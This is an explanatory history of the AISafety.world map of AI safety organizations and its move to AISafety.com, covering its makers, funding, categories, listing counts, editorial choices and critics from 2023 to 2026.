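# The AISafety.world map of AI safety organizations, 2023 to 2026

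## The first map, 2023: who made it and what it showed

AISafety.world, also called the Map of AI Existential Safety, was an illustrated web map of the organizations, funders, training programs, media and communities that work on AI safety. An illustrator known as Hamish Doodles announced it on April 6, 2023. Visitors could hover over an entry to read a short description and click it to open its web page. In *Map of AI Safety v2*, Robertson (2025) recalled that the map became a popular reference tool in the community, and announced the redrawn version that replaced it in April 2025.

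### The field and its newcomers

AI safety is work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, though people define its scope differently. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a catalogue of current research projects, uses the term for work intended to keep "very competent cognitive systems" from having large unintended effects on the world. The map's second name refers to a narrower concern. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as extinction. That definition excludes some work on harms from AI, such as auditing hiring software for bias.

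Much of the discussion of these risks takes place on two websites. LessWrong began as a forum about human reasoning and became one of the main places where people write about the dangers of AI. The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) is the discussion board of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many authors post the same text on both sites, as Hamish Doodles did with the map. Writers there often speak of "alignment", the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it, and of the "alignment ecosystem", the research groups, grantmakers, courses and forums taken together.

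Field-building is work that helps a research field grow, as opposed to the research itself. LessWrong's topic page *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* describes it as the effort to improve the alignment ecosystem. Its priorities include introducing new people to the importance of AI risk, connecting them with key resources and ideas, teaching them the existing literature, supporting existing contributors, and maintaining funding systems. A map of organizations mainly helps connect new people with resources and ideas.

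Newcomers needed the help because the field was made up of many small groups, several of them young, with no obvious place to start. A person who wanted to join had to learn which groups existed before asking which ones were hiring, teaching or giving out money. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* describes, from a newcomer's experience, the difficulty of choosing among seemingly countless organizations and numerous kinds of work. Elverlin, plex and colleagues (2024), who were field-builders, wrote in *AISafety.com* that they often heard from people who had trouble finding the right resources, even though a number of courses, communities, jobs and funders already existed.

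These are personal accounts, and nobody in them measured how many people gave up because they lacked a directory. The posts that LessWrong lists under field-building provide some indirect evidence of demand. They include at least six guides and directories from the half-year or so before the map, among them an "Alignment Org Cheat Sheet" (September 2022), a newcomer's guide to technical AI safety (November 2022) and an overview of organizations and researchers for people in machine learning (February 2023). By April 2023 a newcomer could find plenty of lists, and Hamish Doodles added a picture that put the different kinds of resource in one place.

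### Who made it and who paid

Three parties share the credit. In the announcement, Hamish Doodles (2023), in *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, thanked plex "for getting this project off the ground" and an organization named Nonlinear for motivating and funding it through a bounty. ("AIS" is short for AI safety.)

Hamish Doodles explained things with drawings, and the map fits that line of work. Little is on record about the artist beyond the name and the work. In comments on the EA Forum, Doodles mentioned plans for a video on the history of effective altruism and a project to compress the movement's writings into tweets. Asked about an illustrated calendar, Doodles replied that illustrations take time but are straightforward and fun, and that the ideas and the copy would be the hard part.

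The other individual, plex, writes under a single lower-case name and independently organizes AI safety projects, more than 14 according to plex's own forum profile. In June 2022, ten months before the map appeared, plex made the last edit to LessWrong's definition of field-building. At the time, the topic page also invited people who worked on the ecosystem to message plex for access to a private Slack workspace.

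Many of plex's projects run through Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a largely volunteer group. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Help Improve the AI Alignment Ecosystem by Supporting these Projects* describes AED as a nonprofit that builds and maintains digital infrastructure for AI safety. In practice this means websites, and a fundraising appeal (Alignment Ecosystem Development, 2024) listed a calendar of training programs, a directory of local and online communities, a list of web domains AED holds for future projects, and a deck of flashcards for memorizing the field's organizations. AED recruited through a monthly call where volunteers could find or pitch a project. Robertson, who wrote the 2025 announcement, now leads AED.

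Nonlinear supplied the money. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Nonlinear* describes it as an organization that aims to research, fund and seed AI safety interventions. According to the page, by December 2023 it had received nearly $600,000 in grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $250,000 from the Future Fund. A bounty is money that a funder promises for a particular piece of work, whereas a grant usually pays in advance. Nonlinear was interested in bounties well before the map. Emerson Spartz (2021), in *I'll pay you a $1,000 bounty*, called them powerful and underused in effective altruism, and offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea for a new one attracted funding.

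Hamish Doodles gave no amount or terms for Nonlinear's bounty when he announced the map, and no separate notice of the bounty is on record. It is therefore unclear whether several people competed for it, who judged the result, or whether the payment covered upkeep after launch. The word "motivating" suggests that the offer came before the drawing and was part of the reason for it. Nonlinear was apparently satisfied, since it also paid for a follow-up, the *Interactive AI Governance Map* of March 2024, which builds on the AI safety map and covers organizations that work on policy.

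AED's role is less clear. Hamish Doodles did not call the map an AED project in the announcement, which mentions the group twice, once as the home of the volunteers behind a different website and once in a closing line about its monthly calls, added at plex's request. A reader in April 2023 would have taken the map for the work of one artist, with encouragement from plex and funding from Nonlinear.

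A year later, Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) described the map in the appeal as "Incubated and maintained by AED in collaboration with an EA artist", without naming the artist. In their May 2024 credits for the new AISafety.com, Elverlin and colleagues listed the map among several resources they had adapted from AED projects. In an undated comment, plex referred to "the code we use for aisafety.world" and expected that Hamish would be happy to share it.

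These accounts can all be true. If plex started the project as AED's organizer, "incubated" is a fair word, and AED could have taken over maintenance after the artist finished. But no document records a handover, and a group asking for donations has a reason to describe its role generously. The safest reading is that plex started the map, Hamish Doodles made it, and AED was looking after it by 2024.

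The credits for the map's companion sites are similarly loose. Below the announcement, Hamish Doodles recommended some other AI safety websites that "have nothing to do with me". The LessWrong post attributes them to AI Safety Support, another field-building organization. The EA Forum post is more exact: aisafety.training, a timeline of training opportunities, is by plex and uses AI Safety Support's database; aisafety.video, a list of video and audio resources, is by Jakub Kraus; and aisafety.community, a directory of communities, is by AED volunteers. AED's own account of the training site matches the EA Forum post, claiming credit for the front end and maintenance and crediting AI Safety Support with the data. The EA Forum post is the better guide, and Hamish Doodles also revised it after publication, adding the communities site when a reader praised it in the comments.

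### What a visitor saw

Hamish Doodles promised a "reasonably comprehensive list of organizations, people, and resources" and named seven kinds of entry:

- research organizations
- blogs and forums
- podcasts
- YouTube channels
- training programs
- career support
- funders

Only the first of these does research. Training programs teach people how to do it, career support helps them find a place to do it, and funders pay for it. The other three kinds are media, where a newcomer can read, listen or watch before committing to anything. The selection suits a person who is deciding whether and how to join the field, and it would be of less use to someone who wanted to compare research results. The list was not exhaustive, as the post introduced it with the word "including", and it has no separate heading for the "people" of the opening promise. (The 2025 version has 16 categories.)

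Hamish Doodles did not give the number of entries on the map or the criteria for including them. "Reasonably comprehensive" is therefore the maker's own estimate, which readers could check only if they already knew the field.

Hamish Doodles did not describe the drawing in the post, and readers' comments give only a few details. One reader admired the "amazing drawings". Another, who signed as Kat, found the map entertaining and useful and reported discovering a list of alignment communities "on the Resource Rock". (This may have been Kat Woods, who introduced Nonlinear on the same forum in 2021, in which case the praise came from the map's funder.) Resource Rock is the only place name on record. It suggests that the artist divided the picture into named places and gave at least one a punning name to match its contents. Kat's comment also shows that some entries led to further lists. Kat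 had not known of several things on that list, which is direct evidence that the map helped at least one reader find something new.

### How the makers kept it current

The map's contents came from a public spreadsheet, according to Hamish Doodles's announcement, which linked to it. Editing the spreadsheet therefore changed what visitors saw. The picture seems to have been a separate layer. In another undated comment, plex mentioned working with an artist on a much better "background image", which suggests that the entries sat on top of the drawing. If so, a maintainer could correct a description or a dead link without touching the artwork.

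Anyone who noticed that an organization was missing or wrongly described could suggest a correction by commenting on the spreadsheet, filling in a Google form, or writing in a channel on Discord, a group-chat service. A maintainer then presumably read the suggestion and edited the spreadsheet. The announcement doesn't mention this step, but the request for comments implies it, because readers who could edit the sheet themselves would not have needed to leave any. Nobody recorded who did this work in 2023, how often they did it, or on what grounds they rejected suggestions.

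Any reader could inspect the data behind the map, and people who knew part of the field could report changes in it at no cost to the makers. The 2024 governance map also took corrections through a spreadsheet. The weakness of this method is that it depends on outsiders to notice errors and on someone inside the project to act on them. If an organization closes quietly, there may be nobody left who cares to report it. Robertson later wrote more generally that useful lists of courses, funders or local groups tend to go out of date, and that keeping them current takes considerable time.

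The only public discussion of the post took place on the EA Forum, as the LessWrong copy drew votes but no comments. A reader there soon thanked Hamish Doodles and argued that "coordination" work of this sort was undervalued compared with training, and that the field needed more curation, simplification, synthesis and prioritization. The reader also asked how the map would be resourced in future and whether the work was funded or voluntary. Hamish Doodles replied that Nonlinear had funded it through the bounty and that there were no future plans the artist knew of. The reply invited anyone with ideas for improving or expanding the map to get in touch.

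The map's launch was funded, but it had no known budget for the years that followed. Volunteers and plex's own savings in effect filled the gap. plex wrote of having done this kind of work "self-funded for quite a few years" and counted the map among the results. Alignment Ecosystem Development reported in 2024 that it had funded itself for most of its history. Its appeal that year was meant to let some of its volunteers go full-time. The donation page shows $13,965 raised to cover the map and about ten other projects, a little short of the next milestone of $15,000.

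## The move to AISafety.com and the redrawn map, 2024 to 2025

Søren Elverlin announced the website AISafety.com on LessWrong on May 17, 2024, and the map became one of its pages. In the announcement, *AISafety.com*, Elverlin and colleagues called the site a "list-of-lists". Each page lists one kind of resource, such as courses, communities or funders, and the homepage links to them. The team also meant the site to help newcomers learn about AI safety and then find a way to contribute. AISafety.com gave several of the many kinds of resource on the 2023 map their own pages and kept the map as an overview.

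Most of the material already existed. According to the credits in *AISafety.com*, the team took the map, the communities list, the events and training calendar and a list of volunteer projects from AED's work, and based the funding page on another list that AED maintained. The job listings came from 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, and the reading guide came from AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site about AI safety. The team mainly brought these resources together and made them easier to use.

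In an undated request, *Help us design the interface for AISafety.com*, the site's makers asked what the short summaries of its nine resource sections should contain. They especially wanted to hear from people who knew little about AI. At launch, they asked readers to estimate their chance of using the site within a year or sending it to someone else. One LessWrong reader put the chance of sending it to someone at 90%, but did not expect to use it much personally because many of the resources were already familiar. This is only one answer, but it suggests that experienced people might value the site mostly as something to pass on to newcomers.

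### Who owned the site and who paid for it

Elverlin owned and funded the site in 2024. According to a draft of its *About us* page from about April 2026, he founded AI Safety Danmark in 2016 and bought the AISafety.com domain in 2017, long before the map existed. Melissa Samworth designed the site and built its front end, Robertson checked its quality and looked after the resources, and a developer known as nemo led the work on the underlying systems. The credits also name 18 volunteers, including plex. The *About us* draft lists plex as "Founder, advisor" and Elverlin as project lead. The text under plex's name is a placeholder, so it is unclear whether "founder" refers to the website or to AED.

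Elverlin and colleagues wrote at launch that they had relied on volunteers and on Elverlin "paying out of pocket". They added, "We do not accept donations". But Alignment Ecosystem Development's *AISafety.com Fundraiser* asks for donations to pay for a designer, a content maker and developers, after repeating the account of volunteers and Elverlin's own money. A second fundraising page, *AISafety.com*, asks for help to "continue maintaining and improving the site". The page seems unfinished, with the same sentence printed three times.

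Neither page has a date. The request to "continue" the work suggests that the second page came after the launch, in which case the team had changed its mind about donations. The first page, which shows $0 raised, could be an earlier draft that the team abandoned. People could also donate to Alignment Ecosystem Development as a whole, which listed AISafety.com first among the key projects on its general donation page.

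Grants mattered more than donations. *1-year stipend to continue building and maintaining key digital infrastructure*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's grants database, records $99,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund to AED in October 2023. This is the earliest known money that could have covered the map's upkeep after its launch, although the entry mentions neither the map nor AISafety.com. The stipend also makes the "shoestring budget" of the 2024 announcement harder to interpret, because it was for AED's infrastructure in general and perhaps little of it went to the new site.

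By 2025 the funding was steadier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $91,000 for AED from the donor Jaan Tallinn, about a quarter of one percent of the $34.33 million that the fund's evaluators recommended in that round. The draft *About us* page puts the fund's support at about $100,000 a year. That pays for one full-time salary, one part-time salary, and costs such as website hosting, while everyone else volunteers.

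### Three addresses

The map began at AISafety.world. The Civic Tech Field Guide (2025), a directory of technology projects, recorded it at AISafety.com/landscape-map on February 21, 2025. That page had probably used the name since the launch, because the LessWrong reader who answered the team's questions in 2024 already called it the "landscape map". Robertson published the redrawn version at AISafety.com/map in April 2025.

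The old address kept working after the first of these moves, or at least until shortly before it. urlscan, a service that records what a web address returns, visited AISafety.world on an April 19 and found the old map, with no redirect. The record, *aisafety.world*, gives no year, but the map was marked "Last updated: 8.4.24", which means April 8, 2024 if the day comes first and August 4, 2024 if the month does. If the month comes first, the scan took place in April 2025 at the earliest, when the new map was already online. No later scan is on record, so it is unclear whether the old address now redirects to the new map.

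The scan also fills a gap in the record of the first map by capturing the labels of its roughly 210 entries. More than ten of the entries are individual researchers, so the map did cover the "people" that Hamish Doodles had promised in 2023.

### The redrawn map

Robertson announced the new version on April 15, 2025. User feedback had persuaded the team that the map was useful enough, and had enough room for improvement, to justify a second version. The team aimed to improve its organization, usability and visual design. Robertson did not publish the feedback, so the users' specific complaints are unknown. He thanked plex, Scott Wofford, GhaithA and Tomato for their contributions. He did not say who drew the new picture, and Hamish Doodles is not among the people he thanked.

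The new map has 16 categories, each with its own area in the picture. Robertson listed them without definitions, so the explanations below are based on the names and the kinds of listing that the map's editors have placed under them. The last column gives the nearest match among the seven kinds of entry that Hamish Doodles named in 2023.

| Category in 2025 | What it covers | Nearest kind of entry in 2023 |
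|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | Groups that campaign for action on AI risk, through protests, lobbying or public information | None |
| Blog | Sites where a person or team publishes essays and commentary | Blogs and forums |
| Capabilities research | Companies and laboratories that make AI systems more powerful | Research organizations |
| Career support | Job boards, career advice and mentoring | Career support |
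| Conceptual research | Theoretical work on how to make AI safe, often mathematical or philosophical | Research organizations |
| Empirical research | Experiments and tests on actual AI systems | Research organizations |
| Forecasting | Predictions about how AI will develop, and the platforms that collect them | Research organizations, in part |
| Funding | Grantmakers, investors and guides for donors | Funders |
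| Governance | Work on laws, standards and policies for AI, including government bodies | Research organizations, in part |
| Newsletter | Regular updates by email | None |
| Podcast | Audio interviews and discussions | Podcasts |
| Research support | Practical help for people and groups in the field, such as offices, housing and administration | None |
| Resource | Reference tools, databases and online meeting places | Forums, in part |
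| Strategy | Work on the overall situation, such as which risks matter most and what to do about them | Research organizations, in part |
| Training and education | Courses, fellowships and mentored research programs | Training programs |
| Video | Channels and collections of films and talks | YouTube channels |

The biggest change is that research organizations, a single category in the 2023 announcement, now fall under several headings. Running experiments on language models takes different skills from drafting regulations, and the new headings help newcomers find the groups they might join. The "Capabilities research" heading also identifies organizations whose work makes AI more powerful, which visitors might otherwise assume work mainly on safety.

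The redrawn map mostly gave separate names to kinds of entry that were already on the old one. The labels in *aisafety.world* show that the old map had AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic), policy institutes (GovAI), forecasting platforms (Metaculus), a campaign group (PauseAI) and several newsletters. The seven kinds named in 2023 were only examples, so the first map may have had more than seven divisions. No kind of entry disappeared, although forums no longer appeared in a heading.

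Robertson's team also added a graveyard for discontinued projects because they saw value in being able to view them, though he did not explain what that value was. One likely benefit is that readers who see a defunct group's name in an old post can find out that it has closed. The graveyard also lets the editors remove a group from the main map without deleting its record. Robertson gave no rule for when a project counts as discontinued, and someone still has to notice that it has stopped.

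Below the picture, the same data appears as searchable cards. Readers can browse the picture or search the cards for an organization by name. The old map had a control labeled "Tiles mode", which may have provided some of the same functions.

Readers could propose additions, removals and changes in the comments or through the site's general feedback form. The new map's data was less open than the old map's. The 2023 announcement had linked to the public spreadsheet behind the map, but the 2025 data was in Airtable, an online database service, and the team was only "exploring" a link to it. The team was also considering a button to reset the zoom and recenter the picture, and large printed copies. Robertson had just offered a print to Lighthaven, an event space in Berkeley whose owner also maintains LessWrong. No later announcement on record reports that the team delivered the button, the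 data link or the prints.

### Early reactions

The comments were few and mostly friendly. Eli Kaufman, on the EA Forum, called the map "Beautifully presented and a helpful typology". Another reader, utilistrutil, asked whether the team had deliberately left out the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which gives grants and fellowships to journalists. Robertson replied the same day that it was an oversight. The team had listed Tarbell in AISafety.com's directory of funders but not on the map, and he had now added it.

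On LessWrong, a reader named Tenoke was unsure whether the map was useful, though it "looks cool, at minimum". Tenoke preferred the site's donation guide, which had led to a small donation to AI safety, but had nearly missed the donation link because it looked like ordinary text. Robertson replied that the links had become harder to see since the team brightened the text around them, and that the team would look for ways to make them stand out. According to another comment, a critic of the field had just used the map in an article.

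Tenoke's comment is the only one on record that connects the new site to a concrete action, and the donation guide prompted it. The map may still have helped people who never wrote about it.

Robertson also looked for new entries himself. When the research group Aether posted an update in July 2025, he commented that he had added it to the map and the communities page. He also added Trajectory Labs, an AI safety office in Toronto, to the map. Earlier in 2025, he had said that upkeep of the site's lists was "largely ad hoc" until recently, with the team making changes as it learned of them. Around May 2025, the communities page got a separate interactive map, which shows more than 100 local AI safety groups around the world.

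### The new homepage

Robertson announced a redesigned homepage around November 2025. He wrote that the earlier version "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user". By then AISafety.com had ten resource pages. The map was one of them, and the others covered self-study courses, communities, events and training, funders, advisors, media channels, volunteer projects, jobs and donations.

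The team had found in its user research that many regular users knew of only one or two of the ten pages, but often found the others useful when the researchers showed them. Robertson did not report how many people took part or which pages they knew, so it is unclear how many visitors had missed the map. Still, collecting lists on one site had only partly solved the problem that the site's makers set out to fix, because people who had already found AISafety.com were overlooking resources they wanted.

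The redesign made the pages more visible in the menu at the top of the site and tried to direct visitors to the most relevant ones. The LessWrong reader who had answered the team's questions in May 2024 had asked for a menu at the top of the homepage instead of one that required scrolling. Robertson was also considering a chatbot that would recommend resources based on a person's goals, skills and location. One commenter reported that volunteers at AI Safety Quest, which gives newcomers free guidance calls, shared AISafety.com more often than any other resource. The commenter thought about a third of those calls could be guided tours of the site.

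In spring 2026, the homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, listed the map second, after events and training, under the heading "Explore the ecosystem". Around May 2026, the team added a page for people who want to start an AI safety organization, and that summer it split events and training into two pages. According to *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*, the core team meets volunteers once a year for a long weekend of work on the site. It planned the 2026 meeting for September 17 to 20 in Blackpool, England.

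## The map in 2026: what it lists, how it sorts and how reliable it is

On March 25, 2026, the map had 312 listings, about 50% more than the roughly 210 on the old one. The makers do not publish a total, so the figures below come from a count of the searchable list that day. A listing can have more than one category. The middle column counts each listing once, under its first category, and the last column counts it under every category it has.

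| Category | First category only | Any category |
|---|---|---|
| Training and education | 40 | 44 |
| Empirical research | 34 | 47 |
| Funding | 33 | 36 |
| Governance | 31 | 45 |
| Research support | 25 | 27 |
| Conceptual research | 23 | 27 |
| Blog | 20 | 20 |
| Strategy | 19 | 29 |
| Advocacy | 16 | 23 |
| Resource | 15 | 15 |
| Career support | 12 | 15 |
| Video | 12 | 13 |
| Capabilities research | 9 | 12 |
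| Newsletter | 9 | 10 |
| Forecasting | 8 | 9 |
| Podcast | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 312 | 379 |

Fifty-one listings, about one in six, have more than one category, and the way they are counted changes the ranking. Training and education is the largest category if each listing counts only under its first category, but empirical research and governance both overtake it if every category counts. The editors probably put the category they consider most important first, because the order is not always alphabetical. Halcyon Futures, for example, has "Funding, Career support".

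The rise from 210 to 312 listings does not measure how fast the field grew, because the editors split some organizations into several listings and added some groups that already existed when the old map was online.

### Capabilities research as a test case

Nine listings have capabilities research as their first category. Five are large developers of general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. The sixth, Safe Superintelligence, is trying to build a safe AI system more capable than people. Gray Swan makes tools for assessing the risks of AI models and also develops its own models. Astera Neuro & AGI is a research program that draws on neuroscience for ideas about AI. The ninth listing, Cyborgism, is a strategy rather than an organization. The map describes its aim as speeding up alignment research by combining people with AI systems.

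Three more listings have capabilities research as a second category, after empirical research: EleutherAI, an open-source research lab; the AI Objectives Institute; and Workshop Labs, a company that makes personalized models. So neither total is the number of companies building the most powerful AI systems.

The map does not list Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba or Mistral, which all develop large models. Its makers have not explained these omissions. They may include only developers that newcomers to AI safety are likely to ask about, but that would make Meta's absence odd.

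The second label is more informative. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also listed under "Empirical research", which credits them with safety work, while xAI and DeepSeek are listed only under capabilities research. A contractor surveyed the field in spring 2026 for MATS Research, which runs a mentored research program in AI safety, and similarly wrote in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) that DeepSeek and xAI "basically don't have safety teams".

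Safe Superintelligence also has both labels, though outsiders can hardly check the "Empirical research" one. According to the contractor, the company had raised $3 billion in two years and had an estimated 50 employees, but its only public output seemed to be a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants. The label must therefore rest largely on what the company says it plans to do.

### Organizations, people and documents

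Research groups are a minority of the 312 listings. Conceptual or empirical research is the first category for 57 listings, and another 47 are blogs, newsletters, podcasts or video channels. Some listings are individuals, such as the independent researcher John Wentworth and Roman Yampolskiy, a professor at the University of Louisville. Others are single documents, including an analysis of where AI safety funding comes from and a guide to careers in alignment.

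The governance category includes both government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, and nonprofits that lobby legislators. The funding category includes charitable foundations, a British government research agency and at least four venture capital firms, which invest for a return. People seeking money need to distinguish grants from investments because the two come with different obligations, but they can do so only by reading the short descriptions.

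Some organizations appear several times. 80,000 Hours has separate listings for its job board, its article on AI risk, its podcast and its video channel, but none for the organization as a whole. The Center on Long-Term Risk has one each for its main work, its fund and its fellowship. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and the research group he runs are listed separately, under different categories.

This suits the map's original purpose, because a student who wants a summer fellowship needs the fellowship's page and cares less about the institution behind it. But it also means that 312 is considerably higher than the number of AI safety organizations on the map.

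### How the editors choose

The makers have not published a rule for inclusion. On the map's page, they say it shows the "key organizations, programs, and projects" in AI safety, but they do not define "key". The closest they come to a rule is on the site's homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, where they describe the site's lists as "focused on preventing human extinction from AI".

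Many listings fit that focus only loosely. Manifold Markets is a platform where people bet play money on all sorts of questions. Rethink Wellbeing runs mental health programs for altruists, and Giving What We Can is a community of donors to many causes. The editors seem to use a much wider test, whether a listing would be useful to someone who works on AI risk. They also add groups when readers point out a gap, as Robertson did with the Tarbell Center.

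The list also shows signs of an unexplained ranking. Funders with a single category appear in three consecutive alphabetical runs. The first has seven names, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The second starts again at A and has 13, and the third has ten, including the British agency and three of the venture capital firms. Other categories show a similar pattern. The most likely explanation is that the editors give each listing a level of prominence, which might also decide how large it appears in the picture, but they have not described any such system.

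At least nine listings are for the map's makers or their own projects. Six are AISafety.com and its pages on media channels, advisors, funding, donations and self-study. The other three are AED, its flashcard deck and AISafety.info, which AED helps to maintain. The map also lists the three organizations known to have funded it or its makers: Nonlinear, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. All three are active in AI safety and would belong on any similar map. The self-listings are a small bias because they make up only about 3% of the total, and they are easy to spot because most have "AISafety.com" in their names.

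The wording of the descriptions is a less visible source of bias. Most are neutral summaries of what a group does, but some contain the editors' opinions. According to the map, Google DeepMind has "a strong safety team", the newsletter and podcast publisher ChinaTalk offers "deep, thoughtful coverage", and the AISafety.com funding page is "comprehensive and up-to-date". The OpenAI entry gives no source for its serious claim that roughly half of the company's AI safety researchers left during 2024. The map credits the Midas Project, a watchdog group, with "countering corporate propaganda", which is a supporter's wording. These descriptions are best read as the views of people inside the field.

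### What a listing proves

The MATS contractor's notes are a useful check on the map, because the contractor's task was to find every organization working on AI safety and estimate its staff and annual spending. The contractor worked almost entirely from public information and expected MATS to publish a formal report later in 2026, but no such report is on record. The notes are personal impressions that MATS did not endorse. They do not mention the map, but they discuss more than a dozen of the groups it lists.

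One is Legal Safety Lab, which the map describes as using legal advocacy in Europe to address risks from new technologies. The contractor used its website as an example of a common type, in which someone explains why the problem is important, asks for help, gives contact details and then apparently does nothing more. The contractor added that, by other accounts, this group "may actually be doing some things quietly". The listing may still be accurate, but the example shows how little a visitor can learn from a mission statement, which may be all that an editor had to go on.

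The Alliance for Secure AI Action, in the same category, looked to the contractor like a fancier version of the same kind of site, but it had nine staff and had launched a six-figure advertising campaign in 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation, under governance, had 34 employees and probably spent more than $20 million a year. Each of the three entries on the map has only a name, a sentence or so of description and a link, so a job seeker couldn't tell from them which of the three could hire anyone.

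The map's entry for Ought may be out of date. It describes Ought as a "product-driven research lab" that built Elicit, an AI assistant for researchers. According to the contractor, Ought turned Elicit into a separate company in September 2023, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of its staff there. Ought's research has therefore largely moved to Elicit, which the map does not list separately.

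In a comment on the notes, Austin Chen, a friend of Elicit's cofounders, argued that the donors were probably happy with this outcome. He estimated that Ought had about $8 million from selling its shares in Elicit and could spend it on its charitable mission. He also thought Ought had recently given around $1 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains LessWrong. If he is right, Ought still exists but is now more a funder than a lab. The description may be less misleading on the live map, where visitors can filter listings by status and the editors may have placed Ought in the graveyard.

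The contractor also found that counting people and money was harder than finding names. Nick Fitz appeared in a senior position at four organizations, because he had funded many groups and often took an advisory or leadership role in them. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative handles research expenses for 26 groups and helps Coefficient Giving administer grants, so its budget overlaps with those of other organizations. It also supports work on risks unrelated to AI. Non-Trivial, a program for young researchers, spends perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort on AI. The map lists both organizations without separating out their AI work. This is reasonable for a directory, but adding up the staff or budgets of its listings would count some people and money twice and include a good deal of work on other problems.

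The notes also list groups missing from the map in March 2026, including the Human Line Project, which collects accounts of psychosis linked to AI use; the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing AI's economic benefits; and FlexHEG, an effort to build safeguards into AI chips. The first two fall outside a focus on extinction. FlexHEG's absence is harder to explain, since hardware controls could apply to the most dangerous systems.

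### A directory and a staff count

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the size of the field, which the map does not attempt to do. He listed organizations with their founding dates and estimated how many full-time staff each had working on AI safety. His revised figures are 604 staff at 67 active technical organizations and 500 staff at 49 organizations in areas such as policy and advocacy. The total is about 1,100, up from his estimate of 400 in 2022. He estimated that the number of technical organizations grew by 24% a year and their staff by 21%.

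The number of listings on the map does not show how many people work on AI safety. McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, but the map lists all three under the same two categories.

His figures are rough too. He used Google and an AI research tool to find organizations, then estimated their staff from their websites. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought it had about 18 technical staff, where McAleese had estimated ten. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people McAleese counted there did relevant work. McAleese also listed ten staff for the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the MATS contractor described as a network with no staff. The first commenter objected more broadly that the total covers people at AI safety organizations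 and misses many who do such work elsewhere.

His tables are still useful for testing the map's coverage. About 20 of the roughly 70 technical groups in them have no listing of their own on the map. These include Meta's safety team, security companies such as Lakera and Virtue AI, and university groups led by Dawn Song, Sharon Li and Yaodong Yang. The map seems weakest on academic labs, which matters to students choosing where to do a doctorate. It also omits the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, two policy groups better known for work on AI's present effects on society.

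The map lists Good Ancestors and the Centre for Future Generations, two of the three organizations that a reader told McAleese he had missed. It does not list the third, Pour Demain. The map was also more current on David Krueger's research group, which it placed at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, while McAleese placed it at Cambridge. Both sources reflect the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's shift from technical research to policy and advocacy.

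McAleese recorded that New York University's Alignment Research Group closed in 2024, but the map describes its work in the present tense. As with Ought, the editors may have put the group in the graveyard. But the Future of Humanity Institute, which also closed in 2024 and would be an obvious candidate for the graveyard, is missing from the searchable list. The list may therefore exclude discontinued projects, and the New York group's entry may be out of date.

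The editors were still making corrections in March 2026. Between March 7 and March 25, they changed "Geodesic" to "Geodesic Research" and "Frontier AI Research" to "Frontier AI Safety Research". In the seven categories from advocacy to forecasting, they added one listing, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, and removed none. The MATS contractor hoped that future maps of the field would update themselves by collecting information from websites and processing it with language models. That could catch name changes quickly, but it would help less with groups that stop working but leave their websites online.

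### Who uses the map

The makers have not published visitor numbers, so the evidence of use comes from individual cases. One of the clearest is the flashcard deck based on the map. There is no record of any project accepting the offer to share the map's code.

Failure First uses the map to check for gaps in its own directory. Its *AI Safety Map (AISafety.com)* lists the map as a "meta-resource" for that purpose, not as an organization that does safety work. McAleese likewise used data from MATS. Because directories of this field borrow from one another, a group's appearance in several of them is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were compiled independently.

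The best-known critic to use the map is Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, according to Freethink's *Nirit Weiss-Blatt*. A commenter on Robertson's announcement said the newsletter had used the map the day before in an article called "The Doomers' Dilemma", and joked that its author "appears to be quite a fan of the map". The commenter did not say how the article used it.

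In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt argued more generally that journalists repeat warnings of an AI catastrophe without explaining that two overlapping movements, effective altruism and the rationality community around LessWrong, promote and finance those warnings. She held the donors Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried responsible for the spread of hundreds of organizations. She wanted journalists to report who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the person's work, but she did not ask them to denounce everyone in these movements.

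*You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited Weiss-Blatt's research when he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Weiss-Blatt has her own map of the field, with hundreds of entries, and concludes that the field is "a top down" movement, not a grassroots one. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that the field is more fragmented than that and that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and jobs. He also argued that a risk is no less serious because some wealthy people agree about it. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in Weiss-Blatt's account, said it supports nonpartisan work on AI's risks and believes that technology has greatly improved human life.

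The AISafety.com map can help with only part of this dispute. It lists the main funders and describes Coefficient Giving as the largest in the field of existential risk, which is consistent with Weiss-Blatt's account of where the money comes from. But it does not show who funds whom, so readers cannot tell from it how many groups depend on the same few donors. The listed organizations also do not share a single program, since they include both Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on AI smarter than people, and companies trying to build such AI.
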